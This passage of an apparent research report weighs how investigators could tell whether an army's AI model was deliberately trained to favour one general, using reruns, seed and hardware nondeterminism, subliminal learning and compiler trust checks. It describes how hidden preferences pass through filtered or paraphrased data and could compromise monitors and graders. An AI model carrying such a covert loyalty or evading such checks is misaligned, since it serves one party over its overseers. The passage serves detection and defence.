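Several findings give reason to trust a single rerun more. In the PolyPythias project, van der Wal and colleagues found their 50 pretraining runs largely consistent. Models of the same size learned at similar rates, reached similar accuracy and had similar internal representations of language features such as parts of speech. Only two runs stood out, and both had sudden jumps in error during training.

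However, those two runs were among the ten at the largest size, so a fifth of the largest models were outliers. Models with similar accuracy also often disagreed on individual questions. Models with different seeds scored about 0.5 for agreement, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means they always agree. As with the jailbreak results, the runs were more alike in how well they did than in which answers they gave.

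Van der Wal and colleagues also saw large differences in gender bias between seeds, but they put these down to small and unreliable tests. That explanation is less convincing for the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found, because random test errors would not normally line up with a stereotype. At the extremes of the main pattern of disagreement among their sentence-rating models, some models treated "woman" as contradicting jobs such as carpenter or mechanic, and others did not.

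Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, makes the strongest case that most of the apparent difference between seeds is luck with particular test pictures. He trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. He then split the test pictures into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. He estimated that the runs' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.03 points on fresh pictures of the same kind, compared with 0.15 on the test itself.

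The army can use the same check by dividing the 200 staged disputes into two sets of 100 and scoring every rerun on each. If the reruns that favour the general most in one set also do so in the other, the reruns differ in loyalty. If the two rankings are unrelated, the differences in score are noise, and the army should write more disputes before paying for more training.

Test noise probably explains little of the variation that matters for loyalty, though. Jordan found that true accuracy varied much more between runs when the test images were unlike the training images. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on ordinary images, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 points on similar images and 0.257 on sketches. A staged dispute between two headquarters is also unlike most of the army model's training data. The army's measurement error of about 2.5 points is far too small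 to produce a spread like the one in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

### Whether larger models vary less

Larger models may agree more between runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how closely PolyPythias models with different seeds matched in their next-token probabilities. Early in training the models became more alike because they were all learning how common each word is. They grew apart as they began to use context, then slowly converged again. The larger models converged faster in this last phase, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started.

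Fehlauer and colleagues found that models came to agree on common words and on words such as "the" and "of", but ended training further apart on rare words than they had begun. Names of little-known people are rare words, so runs may differ more in how they treat an obscure colonel than in how they treat a famous general. The study did not test names, but if its finding holds for rare words in general, a loyalty to the colonel that returned in every full rerun would be harder to attribute to the ordinary training text.

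Other comparisons across model sizes give mixed results. In the jailbreak study, changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for 1 billion, which is at most a slight improvement with size. Jordan found that the larger version of BERT varied far more between fine-tuning runs than the smaller one, with a standard deviation in true accuracy of about 2.1 points against 0.2. Candour varied more in Feng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model than in their 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training on insecure code produced emergent misalignment consistently only in very large models.

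None of these studies repeated the whole training of a leading model. The PolyPythias models stop at 410 million parameters, and Chang and colleagues stopped at 1 billion because they needed several complete pretraining runs of each recipe. Schreiber and Goldstein used a 671-billion-parameter model, but they repeated only a short fine-tuning stage, and only once. Leading models also go through much more reinforcement learning than the models in these experiments, which could fix their dispositions more firmly or let random variation change them more. An army that asked a leading developer for one clean rerun would have no published figure for how much the result might differ with another seed.

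## Whether repeating the seed reproduces the model

Repeating the seed doesn't fix everything about a training run on the graphics processors (GPUs) that developers normally use. The army's developers could reuse the original seed to give a clean rerun the same starting weights and order of examples, which would avoid the changes in disposition that a new seed might cause. But if the model's loyalty changed, they still couldn't be sure that the missing dialogues were the reason.

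### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because the machine rounds after every addition, a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

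Real machines keep more digits, so their errors are smaller. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 0.2 and a number close to 13.16. Adding them in two different orders produces different 32-bit totals, which still differ after rounding to 16 bits.

Training consists largely of long sums. A GPU splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads, then combines the partial results in an order that depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation. Software selects a kernel based on the shape of the data, the hardware and sometimes a quick speed trial. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same speed trials on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The trials selected the same settings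 on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the trials on one GPU changed the selected settings for 1 of the 9.

Some kernels add partial sums in whatever order the threads finish, so even two runs on one machine can differ. The order also changes with the number of examples the GPU processes at once and the number of GPUs sharing the work. Different makes of GPU may round intermediate results differently.

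The same seed can produce different random numbers on different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues explain that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed because each has its own generator.

Lower-precision number formats make the problem worse. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) spread an 8-billion-parameter model over four GPUs instead of two and counted how many next-token predictions changed. The count was 18 times higher in a 4-bit format than in a common 16-bit one.

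### How a rounding difference grows

Each training step calculates new weights from the current ones, so earlier differences carry forward. Chang and colleagues measured this in three runs of a model with 1 billion parameters, all with the same seed, code and starting weights. After one step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed between runs. The overall distance between runs was about 2.5 millionths of the size of the weights, but by step 100 it had grown to about 2%. No difference appeared in the training log, which showed figures to four digits, until steps 4 to 6, and the logged error was the same across runs until somewhere between steps 7 and 26.

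By step 2,500 of a full-length rerun, the distance from the original model had reached 86% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. It ended at 94%.

Earlier studies had found the same sensitivity in smaller networks. Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that changing one bit of one starting weight made final performance vary about as much as any other source of randomness did. Zhuang and colleagues (2022) showed that randomness from software and hardware alone can make runs with fixed seeds diverge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all randomness, copied a network partway through training, altered the copy slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, altering a single weight was enough to make the two networks end up in different loss basins.

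That sensitivity faded quickly as training went on, and pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random starting weights. But more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

### Pretraining again from the same seed

Two models can have very different weights and still behave alike, so the army needs evidence about behaviour. Chang and colleagues repeated the pretraining of one model twice, using its original seed. The starting weights and the order of the data matched exactly. The researchers then gave the models the same safety training and compared which jailbreak prompts worked on each.

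| What the two models share | Mean correlation between the prompts that work |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The pretraining seed, but not the run | 0.844 |
| The recipe only | 0.814 |

Repeating the seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between a different seed and a shared run. Chang and colleagues also trained models that shared only the starting weights or only the data order with another run. The correlation was 0.822 in each case, compared with 0.823 for comparable pairs that shared neither, so neither factor had a detectable effect by itself.

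A change of equipment does not explain the result. The two reruns used the same hardware and software, yet they correlated with each other at 0.851, little higher than their correlations with the original (0.839 and 0.842). Sharing a seed gave no advantage on harmless prompts, where the two reruns correlated at 0.839, below the 0.851 for models with different seeds.

All these comparisons involve reruns of one fairly small model, and the researchers had not turned on any setting that forces additions to happen in a fixed order. Under ordinary conditions, though, an army that repeated pretraining with the recorded seed would get a model nearly as different from the original as one trained with a new seed, so it could not treat the result as a copy.

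### Reinforcement learning with a fixed seed

Reinforcement learning can magnify rounding differences in another way. A tiny change in a probability may alter one word of an answer, which can change the rest of the answer and its score, so the model then trains on different text.

Feng and colleagues tested this on the puzzle experiment in which they had measured how often models admit failure. Each training step used 32 answers, which the GPU could process all at once or in smaller portions whose results it added up. In exact arithmetic, the choice makes no difference. They kept the seed and prompt order fixed and changed only the portion size.

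| Answers processed at once | Failures admitted | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 46.3% |
| 2 | 51.9% | 35.4% |
| 4 | 83.6% | 43.5% |
| 8 | 78.7% | 41.2% |
| 16 | 84.8% | 36.5% |
| 32 | 64.4% | 32.7% |

The admission rates span 66 percentage points, about as much as they did across 20 different seeds. Yet when runs started from identical weights, a different portion size changed the size and direction of one weight update by only about 2%. The runs gave identical answers in the first step and diverged only after their updates began to differ.

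Changing the hardware had a similar effect. The model admitted 78.7% of its failures after a run on NVIDIA's B200 processors and 20.4% after one on H200 processors, though it solved a similar share of puzzles both times. When Feng and colleagues changed nothing, all five repeats matched the original bit for bit, even across two machines with the same type of GPU. The large differences therefore came from the changes in set-up, not from uncontrolled noise.

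Randomness late in training can matter just as much. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of one run at step 150 of 300 and continued it ten times, changing only the random choices in the answers the model generated afterwards. The final admission rates ranged from 11.2% to 88.0%. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, and the median standard deviation across all eight was 10 points. When they continued the same run from step 240, the rates still ranged from 17.7% to 53.0%.

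For the army, resuming from a checkpoint saved just before the reward-code edit would avoid chance differences from the earlier stages, but not those that arise during the rest of the reinforcement learning.

### Making a run repeat exactly

The developers can repeat a training run exactly if they plan for it. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, which gives the same result every time on one machine with unchanged software, from reproducibility, which gives the same result on different hardware as well.

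To make training deterministic, developers use kernels that always add numbers in the same order, and they keep the hardware and the division of work unchanged. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly. The slowdown can be small, and Rhyner and colleagues list it as 2% for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for training large models. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses deterministic kernels in its leading models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using them for pretraining, later training and ordinary use with minimal loss of speed.

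Getting the same results on different types of GPU is harder. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the company that trains the model calculates in 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits, so rounding removes most of them. Rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one GPU may round it up and another down. The company therefore records which way it rounded such values, and an auditor with a different GPU copies those decisions.

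Rounding without the shared record did not stop the models from diverging. With the record, the final weights matched exactly for every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU types, and the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. The main drawback is storage, since even the compressed record took about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2, a small language model.

Later work used larger models. Donaghy and colleagues made every kind of processor add numbers in the same order and replaced the usual random-number generators with one that gives the same numbers everywhere. Rhyner and colleagues instead avoided rounding wherever they could. The products of 4-bit numbers have so few digits that a 32-bit total can usually hold their sum exactly, and an exact sum is the same in any order. Their software uses slower exact arithmetic wherever it cannot guarantee that the total will be exact.

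| Work | What the researchers trained | Exact match across | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | An image classifier with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2 with 117 million (fine-tuning only) | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the company, 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor |
| Donaghy and colleagues | A language model with 1.6 billion parameters, through the whole of pretraining | NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple chips | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training |
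| Rhyner and colleagues | A language model with 8 billion parameters, for 200 steps | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and different ways of dividing the work | About 1.1 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary 4-bit training |

In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the answers while another does the training, and the two may spread the model over different numbers of GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes how to align the order of addition so that both programs calculate identical probabilities. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that developers of open software have made complete reinforcement-learning runs reproducible, and describes exact repetition of large models as a solvable engineering problem.

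These methods have to be in place before the original run. If the army's developers used ordinary kernels, nobody recorded the order in which the threads finished. Switching to deterministic software afterwards would make the reruns repeatable but would not recover the original calculation.

### Why a clean rerun still leaves the original path

If training is deterministic, an auditor can replay the original run and check its weights. A clean rerun uses different data, so even with everything else fixed, it matches the original only until the first batch that contained one of the contractor's dialogues. The weights then differ, and the difference carries into every later step.

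Removing data is also a bigger disturbance than rounding. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, a 2% change in one update was enough to make runs diverge widely. Removing one dialogue from a batch of 32 would probably change the update by more than that, and the developers would be removing many.

The developers could remove the dialogues in more than one way. They could close the gaps, which would move every later example forward and change the contents of the batches. They could also leave the gaps, which would keep the remaining examples in their original batches but make some batches smaller. These are two different runs, and one might produce a loyal model while the other does not. The seed does not determine which of them is "the original run without the dialogues".

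Once the developers have chosen a way of removing the dialogues, a deterministic clean rerun shows how training this particular model would have ended without them. It doesn't settle whether the dialogues were responsible for the loyalty, because in a process this sensitive, removing harmless material could have the same effect. Suppose that removing 50 routine supply reports, with the same seed, also produced an impartial model. The loyalty would then have depended on the reports in the same sense as it depended on the dialogues, but it would be unreasonable to hold the clerk who wrote the reports responsible.

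Control-removal reruns with the original seed can reveal this problem. Suppose the developers make ten, each leaving out a different set of unsuspected dialogues, and four of the models lose the loyalty. If the clean rerun also loses it, that is weak evidence against the contractor, because removing irrelevant material had the same effect in 40% of the controls. The evidence is stronger if all ten controls keep the loyalty and only the clean rerun loses it. If the contractor's dialogues were no different from the others, there would be only a 1 in 11 chance that the one exception was the clean rerun.

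If training is deterministic, a full rerun with the original seed and an identical set-up copies the original run, so a loyalty that arose by luck will return every time. Five such reruns therefore give no more information about the recipe than one. To find out how often the recipe produces the loyalty, the developers have to change the seed.

### What pairing seeds still gains

The developers can use new seeds and still pair the arms, training one full and one clean rerun with each seed. If some seeds tend to produce high loyalty scores in both arms, comparing the two models in each pair removes part of that variation. For two arms with the same standard deviation σ, and a correlation ρ between the scores in a pair:

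variance of the difference within a pair = 2σ² × (1 − ρ)

Pairing gains nothing if there is no correlation, but a correlation of 0.5 cuts the number of runs needed by about half. If σ is 20 points and removing the dialogues lowers the average score from 88% to 52%, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of runs per arm from seven to four, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to two. These figures are rough because the investigators would also have to estimate the correlation.

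The correlation between runs that share a seed, one in each arm, probably depends on where the reruns start. If they repeat pretraining, it is likely to be low, since sharing the starting weights or the data order made no detectable difference to the jailbreak results. Short fine-tuning from a shared base model may give a higher correlation, because Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks much more stable. Reinforcement learning could remove that advantage. In Feng and colleagues' 20 main runs, the ranking by admission rate halfway through training had a correlation of only 0.14 with the final ranking, though with so few runs the true figure could be as high as 0.56. If a run's own halfway rank is such a poor guide to its final rank, the result of its partner in the other arm may be a poor guide too, even with a shared seed.

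When training is deterministic, the two runs in a pair should have identical weights until the first suspect dialogue. Investigators can compare hashes of the weights up to that step, and a mismatch would show that the developers had changed something besides the dialogues. This check works even if the final scores are uncorrelated, and pairing adds almost no work because the developers have to choose seeds anyway.

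### Conclusions that hold when the outputs differ

A study's conclusions can stay the same on different hardware even when most of the model's outputs change. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) examined how prompts, length limits and other settings affect language models' test scores. They repeated part of the work on a second GPU, using a small model specialised in research on ageing. At least one token changed in 58% of the model's answers, but the study's verdicts stayed the same.

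Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that changing one component of the software that runs a model altered the text on 39% to 55% of prompts. He distinguishes three standards of repeatability: identical text, the same result on each task, and the same overall statistics. The army's loyalty score has to meet only the last. The model can word an order differently on another GPU, provided it favours the general in about the same share of disputes.

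Both findings concern finished models, whose weights no longer change, so a rounding difference affects only the answer being generated. In training, a rounding difference changes the weights and so affects all the training that follows. Even a finished model's overall score can vary. Cooper and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy on a mathematics test differed by up to 9% across 12 hardware and software set-ups.

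Differences that look like hardware effects can also have simpler causes. Cooper and colleagues tested a model whose standard prompt included the current date. When their tests ran over two calendar days, as many as 37.6% of prompts gave different results on different GPUs only because the date had changed. The army's investigators should therefore fix the date in their staged disputes and test every model on the same equipment.

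Investigators could ask the developers to do both the full and the clean reruns on two types of GPU. If the clean reruns are less loyal than the full reruns on both types, the conclusion does not depend on the rounding errors of one type, even though no two of the models will have the same weights.

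## Whether the suspected data or code can be taken out completely

A clean rerun tests the suspect data or code only if the developers remove all of it and change nothing else. If they leave some tampered material in, the loyalty can return in every clean rerun, and the investigators will blame the rest of the training recipe. Removing too much can make the loyalty disappear for reasons unrelated to tampering, and the investigators will then blame the contractor. Controlling the seed and the rounding errors doesn't prevent either mistake.

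### Preferences that pass through innocent-looking data

Reading the contractor's dialogues and deleting those in which officers defer to the general may not fully clean the fine-tuning data, because a model can pick up a preference from text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that referred to the animal. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on those numbers. The student named the animal as its favourite more often than a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

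*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and also tested politicians. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the comparison student. Yet a simple statistical classifier could barely tell a biased teacher's numbers from an ordinary teacher's, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.5. The effect hardly appeared in one of the three models, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal.

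*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as fragile. The effect appeared with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, but disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt: one student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the training system prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. The army's investigators should therefore find out which fine-tuning method the developers used, and run the staged disputes with both the training system prompt and the one the army uses.

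In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a more robust effect in ordinary questions and answers. They had a teacher model answer everyday requests briefly while favouring one of four subjects, then filtered out every answer with a detectable reference to that subject. After training on the remaining answers, models from other families usually named the subject as their favourite, whereas models trained on an unbiased teacher's answers almost never did.

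The researchers then tried to clean the data. They told a language model how the teacher had produced the answers and which subject it favoured, but the model flagged at most 5.8% of the examples, roughly the share it flagged in harmless data. They also had a different model rewrite every answer in its own words. The table gives the share of answers in which two OpenAI models named the favoured subject after training. For comparison, it includes models trained on the original answers with a random 10% removed.

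| Favoured subject | GPT-4.1, random 10% removed | GPT-4.1, every answer paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini, random 10% removed | GPT-4.1 mini, every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

On average, paraphrasing lowered the rate from 58% to 36%. That is a larger drop than the "marginal" reduction Draganov and colleagues describe, but paraphrasing almost completely stopped the transfer in only one of eight cases. The rise for the United Kingdom may be due to chance, since each figure comes from about 50 questions.

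Naming a favourite country is much simpler than working out how to serve a principal. The post *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* calls the gap large and leaves open whether innocent-looking data could produce a strategic loyalty. The army's model lies in between, because it consistently favours the general but may not be planning anything. The investigators can't assume that rewriting the dialogues in neutral language would remove whatever made the model favour the general.

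### Why removal by source is safer than removal by content

Deleting flagged examples often fails because the features a reader notices may not be the ones that affect the model. In *A balloon effect* (2026), researchers almost eliminated one visible statistical difference between two teachers' number data and found no detectable reduction in the transfer of the teachers' preference. Most of the transfer came from the 12% of tokens on which the two teachers' predictions diverged. Students trained on those tokens alone acquired 1.17 times the usual preference, compared with 0.14 times for students trained without them. Finding such tokens requires access to the teachers, which the army's investigators are unlikely to have.

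Data attribution doesn't depend on what the text appears to be about, so it might find examples that readers miss. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three attribution methods on three models, with three animals for each model and ten training runs for each result. When a Qwen model had picked up a preference for dogs, retraining it without the examples that the best method ranked highest could push the preference below its original level. The same method worked less well for elephants. In an OLMo model, ranking whole examples revealed almost nothing except for dogs. The researchers found no consistent explanation for these differences.

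Filters may improve. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and prevents subliminal transfer without harming the student's performance at its task. For now, the developers would do better to remove everything the suspect produced, however harmless it looks. If the contractor delivered 5,000 dialogues and a filter caught 5.8% of them, 4,710 would remain in the training data.

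Removal by source has to include material derived from the dialogues, such as paraphrases, translations and summaries. If the contractor used a language model to write the dialogues, the developers should also remove any other data that the same model wrote under the contractor's instructions. This depends on records of who produced each file. Without them, the developers may have to search by content instead.

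### A loyalty older than the restart point

Starting the reruns from the base model assumes that the base model was impartial. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of attacks on the AI supply chain, considers cases in which a supplier's base model is compromised before the buyer fine-tunes it. Every clean rerun from such a model could be loyal, which is the same result an ambiguous specification would produce.

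The developers can test the base model by fine-tuning it on just enough neutral material for it to take part in the exercises, and then scoring it. If it already favours the general, they can repeat the test on earlier checkpoints to find out when the preference appeared. That would narrow the search, but it wouldn't show that anyone planted the preference, since the base model could have picked it up from ordinary text about a famous general.

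The loyalty may also come from another model used in training. A teacher model may have written some of the answers, and a judge model may have scored others. Replacing the contractor's dialogues would leave both influences in place.

A judge model can pass a preference to a student model without writing any of the text the student is trained on. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), an unbiased student wrote sequences of numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal labelled which sequences were better. Training on those labels shifted the student's preference towards the judge's animal, and training on the reversed labels shifted it away. In some cases a second round of labelling and training strengthened the effect.

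Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found the same kind of transfer when the student received only a score for each of its own answers. They compared students whose judges preferred different animals. In 17 of 48 set-ups, the student's preferences shifted detectably towards its judge's preferred animal. The shifts were small, and a mid-sized one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. In further tests, undesirable traits such as rudeness also passed from judge to student.

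The developers should therefore list every model that wrote or scored training data and check each one for the same loyalty, especially any earlier version of the army's own model, which may already have had it. They could also repeat the scoring with a judge from another model family. The investigators need to check their own tools too, because a loyal grader could make a loyal model look impartial. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* warns that a loyalty that has spread to other models may have compromised the monitors as well.

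### When the model writes its own later data

In reinforcement learning, removing the dialogues also changes the answers on which the model later trains. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* divides the effect of an early item on the finished model into two parts:

total effect = average effect with the later data held fixed + effect of the change in the later data

The first part takes less work to study, because the developers can train the new model on the answers that the original model wrote. The paper gives a small example in which this method gives the estimated effect the wrong sign. A learner chooses repeatedly between two options and adjusts its choices according to the rewards. It tries the worse option, receives nothing and moves towards the better one. If the researchers discount that first result but keep the later choices fixed, the learner seems to end up better off. If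 they let it choose again, it ends up worse off, because it no longer has the result that moved it towards the better option.

The paper proves that records with the later data held fixed cannot, in general, supply the missing part. Even knowing how likely every possible sequence of later data was, and how the learner would respond to each, is not enough, because those facts don't show how a changed learner would alter the data it goes on to collect. The error becomes small when each training update is small and the learner keeps trying both options. Halving the update size then cuts the upper limit on the error to about a quarter.

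There is also an exception when the learner affects later data only through its own choices. Researchers can then give more weight to recorded choices that the changed learner would have made more often. Training a language model on a fixed set of questions with fixed reward code roughly fits this description. But a long run involves so many choices that a few recorded sequences would probably dominate the estimate.

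A clean rerun captures both parts of the effect if the new model generates its own answers. The developers also need to look for saved answers from the original run. If they put the best of those answers into a later fine-tuning set, removing the dialogues would still leave text written by a model that had already learned from them. They should discard such sets and build new ones in every arm of the experiment, including the control-removal reruns.

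### Undoing a code change

The reward-code edit looks easier to remove, since the commit history records exactly which lines changed. But one piece of code can affect several stages. If the developers also used the edited scoring program to select fine-tuning examples, restoring the old version would not change the examples already selected. The developers would need to rebuild every file that the edited version had produced.

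Later code edits may depend on the suspect one. If the developers undo only the suspect lines, they may create a program that never existed and doesn't work properly. If they restore the version from before the edit, they also undo any unrelated corrections made since. To separate the effect of the suspect edit from that of the corrections, they could add a rerun that keeps the edit but leaves out the corrections.

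The tools that run the restored code could also be the source of the loyalty. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes incidents in which software added hidden malicious branches to a model file only when saving it. It also notes that compromised processors can produce a backdoor without changing the weights. Retraining with the same tools might therefore reproduce the loyalty even if the data and code are clean.

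### Wheeler's answer to the self-reinserting backdoor

Computer security has an older version of this problem. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, which a computer can run. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how an altered compiler could insert a backdoor into another program and also reinsert the alteration whenever it compiled a new version of itself. The source code would show no sign of tampering, and rebuilding the compiler from clean source would not remove the alteration, because the altered compiler would do the rebuilding.

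Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), sets out a way to detect this with a second, independent compiler. In the simplest case, where developers built the suspect compiler from its own source code, the check has three steps:

1. Use the independent compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new compiler, whose instructions will differ from the suspect's but which should do what the source code specifies.
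2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the two files match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code. Wheeler proved this formally and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large and widely used one. The proof assumes that the independent compiler contains nothing that would affect the result. In practice, a match also requires the suspect compiler to produce the same output every time from the same input. Somebody still has to read the source code after a match, because the source itself may be harmful. A mismatch may come from malice, but also from an ordinary defect or an incomplete record of how the developers built the original.

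The army's developers could apply this check directly to the compilers behind their training software. It works less well on training itself, with the recipe as source code and the model as the executable, because two runs of one recipe can produce models with different loyalties, while two correct compilers should produce programs that behave alike. If the developers use the methods that give identical weights on different processors, they can run the recipe on two independent systems and compare the results bit by bit. A match would show that neither system had added anything, unless both had added the same thing. Without those methods, they can only compare the behaviour of groups of models.

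*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes a similar check, in which several cloud providers that do not collude run the same training and the customer compares intermediate checkpoints. The customer can limit the cost by having them train smaller models, but a small model might not develop the loyalty.

A successful check also helps less with training data than with source code. Once programmers know that a compiler matches its source, they can look for malicious instructions in text they understand. Investigators who know that a model matches its recipe may still read all the training data without finding the cause of the suspected loyalty, as the experiments on subliminal learning show.

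Wheeler's warning about "pop-up" attacks applies more directly. In these attacks, somebody adds malicious code to one version of a program's source and deletes it from the next. A compiler built from the bad version can carry the alteration forward even though the latest source is clean. The developers should therefore rebuild any tool they built while the suspect edit was in place. Wheeler recommends doing such checks on machines that are disconnected from outside networks and set up from trustworthy copies of the software.

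With AI coding agents, the problem extends to the people and programs that repair the code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) shows that poisoned benchmarks can contaminate coding agents that modify themselves, though not every vulnerability, benchmark or model the researchers considered led to a workable attack. Developers who use an agent to restore the reward code should choose one that the suspects had no chance to influence.

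### Removing too much

The more thoroughly the developers remove the contractor's work, the more they also change the model in other ways. Suppose the contractor's batch contained nearly all the training material about disputes between headquarters. Without it, the model might respond to every dispute with a vague reply that helps neither side. The graders would record ties, and the model would score about 50% and look impartial, but it would have lost its ability to handle disputes along with its loyalty. The graders should therefore also record how well each model drafts orders and reports.

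Removing very little can also coincide with a large change. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed one of 1,200 records of an agent's work. The rate of unsafe behaviour in one student model rose from 8.8% to 27.8%, and the average over three seeds rose from 35.5% to 41.8%. The removed record was a harmful example, so the increase was probably chance. If the rate had fallen by as much, a researcher with a single run might have concluded that the record had caused the behaviour.

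Reruns that remove control data help with both problems if the controls match the contractor's dialogues in topic, length and style, and enter training at a similar point. Otherwise the developers might compare the loss of all command disputes with the loss of some routine supply reports. Weckbecker and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant in another way, by dividing their data into ten equal parts and training a separate model on each.

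If only the contractor wrote about command disputes, there is no matching material to remove. The developers can then add reruns in which they replace the contractor's data with the same amount of data about the same situations from another source. The replacement data should leave open which headquarters is in command, so that it doesn't also train the model to be even-handed.

Draganov and colleagues made both comparisons. When they removed a random 10% of the everyday answers written by a teacher told to favour Ronald Reagan, GPT-4.1 still named him 80% of the time. When they instead used answers the same teacher had written without that instruction, the rate was close to zero. The random removal was much smaller than the replacement, so it is weak evidence of what losing a large batch would do. But the replacement data kept the same kinds of question and brief style, so the teacher's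 bias is the most likely cause of the model's preference for Reagan.

The army would learn the most if the loyalty disappeared both when the developers dropped the dialogues and when they replaced them, but survived in the control-removal reruns. If it disappears when they drop the dialogues but returns when they replace them, the model may just need some training on disputes before its preference shows, and the contractor's particular wording is unlikely to be the cause.

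The army's loyal model and models closely related to it should not write the replacement dialogues. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that hidden traits pass much less readily between different models than between copies of the same one. An unrelated model is a better choice, but the investigators should first check it for the same loyalty, because the preferences in *Phantom Transfer* passed between model families.

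### What each outcome supports

Investigators can measure whether the clean reruns are loyal, but they have to judge from records whether the removal was complete. Removal is complete if nothing the suspect contributed still affects the rerun, either directly or through other models, saved files or tools. The table assumes that full reruns and control-removal reruns usually produce loyal models, that the clean models can still handle disputes, and that there are enough reruns to rule out chance.

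| | Loyalty absent from the clean reruns | Loyalty present in the clean reruns |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal complete** | The suspect ingredients helped to cause the loyalty. This supports tampering if the records also show an unauthorised change. | The rest of the recipe can produce the loyalty by itself. This supports an ambiguous specification and counts against the suspect ingredients as a necessary cause. |
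| **Removal incomplete** | The part that the developers removed was necessary for the loyalty. The remaining material was not enough to produce it, but may still have contributed to it or have other effects. | The remaining material or the rest of the recipe could be responsible. This neither clears the contractor nor supports tampering until the developers find and remove what they missed. |

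## What reruns cost and what cheaper tests can show

Five reruns in each of three arms would cost about $445,000 for a modest model with 7 billion parameters, and several billion dollars for a leading one. Cheaper tests can answer part of the question, but each replaces some of the retraining with an assumption.

### The price of a training run

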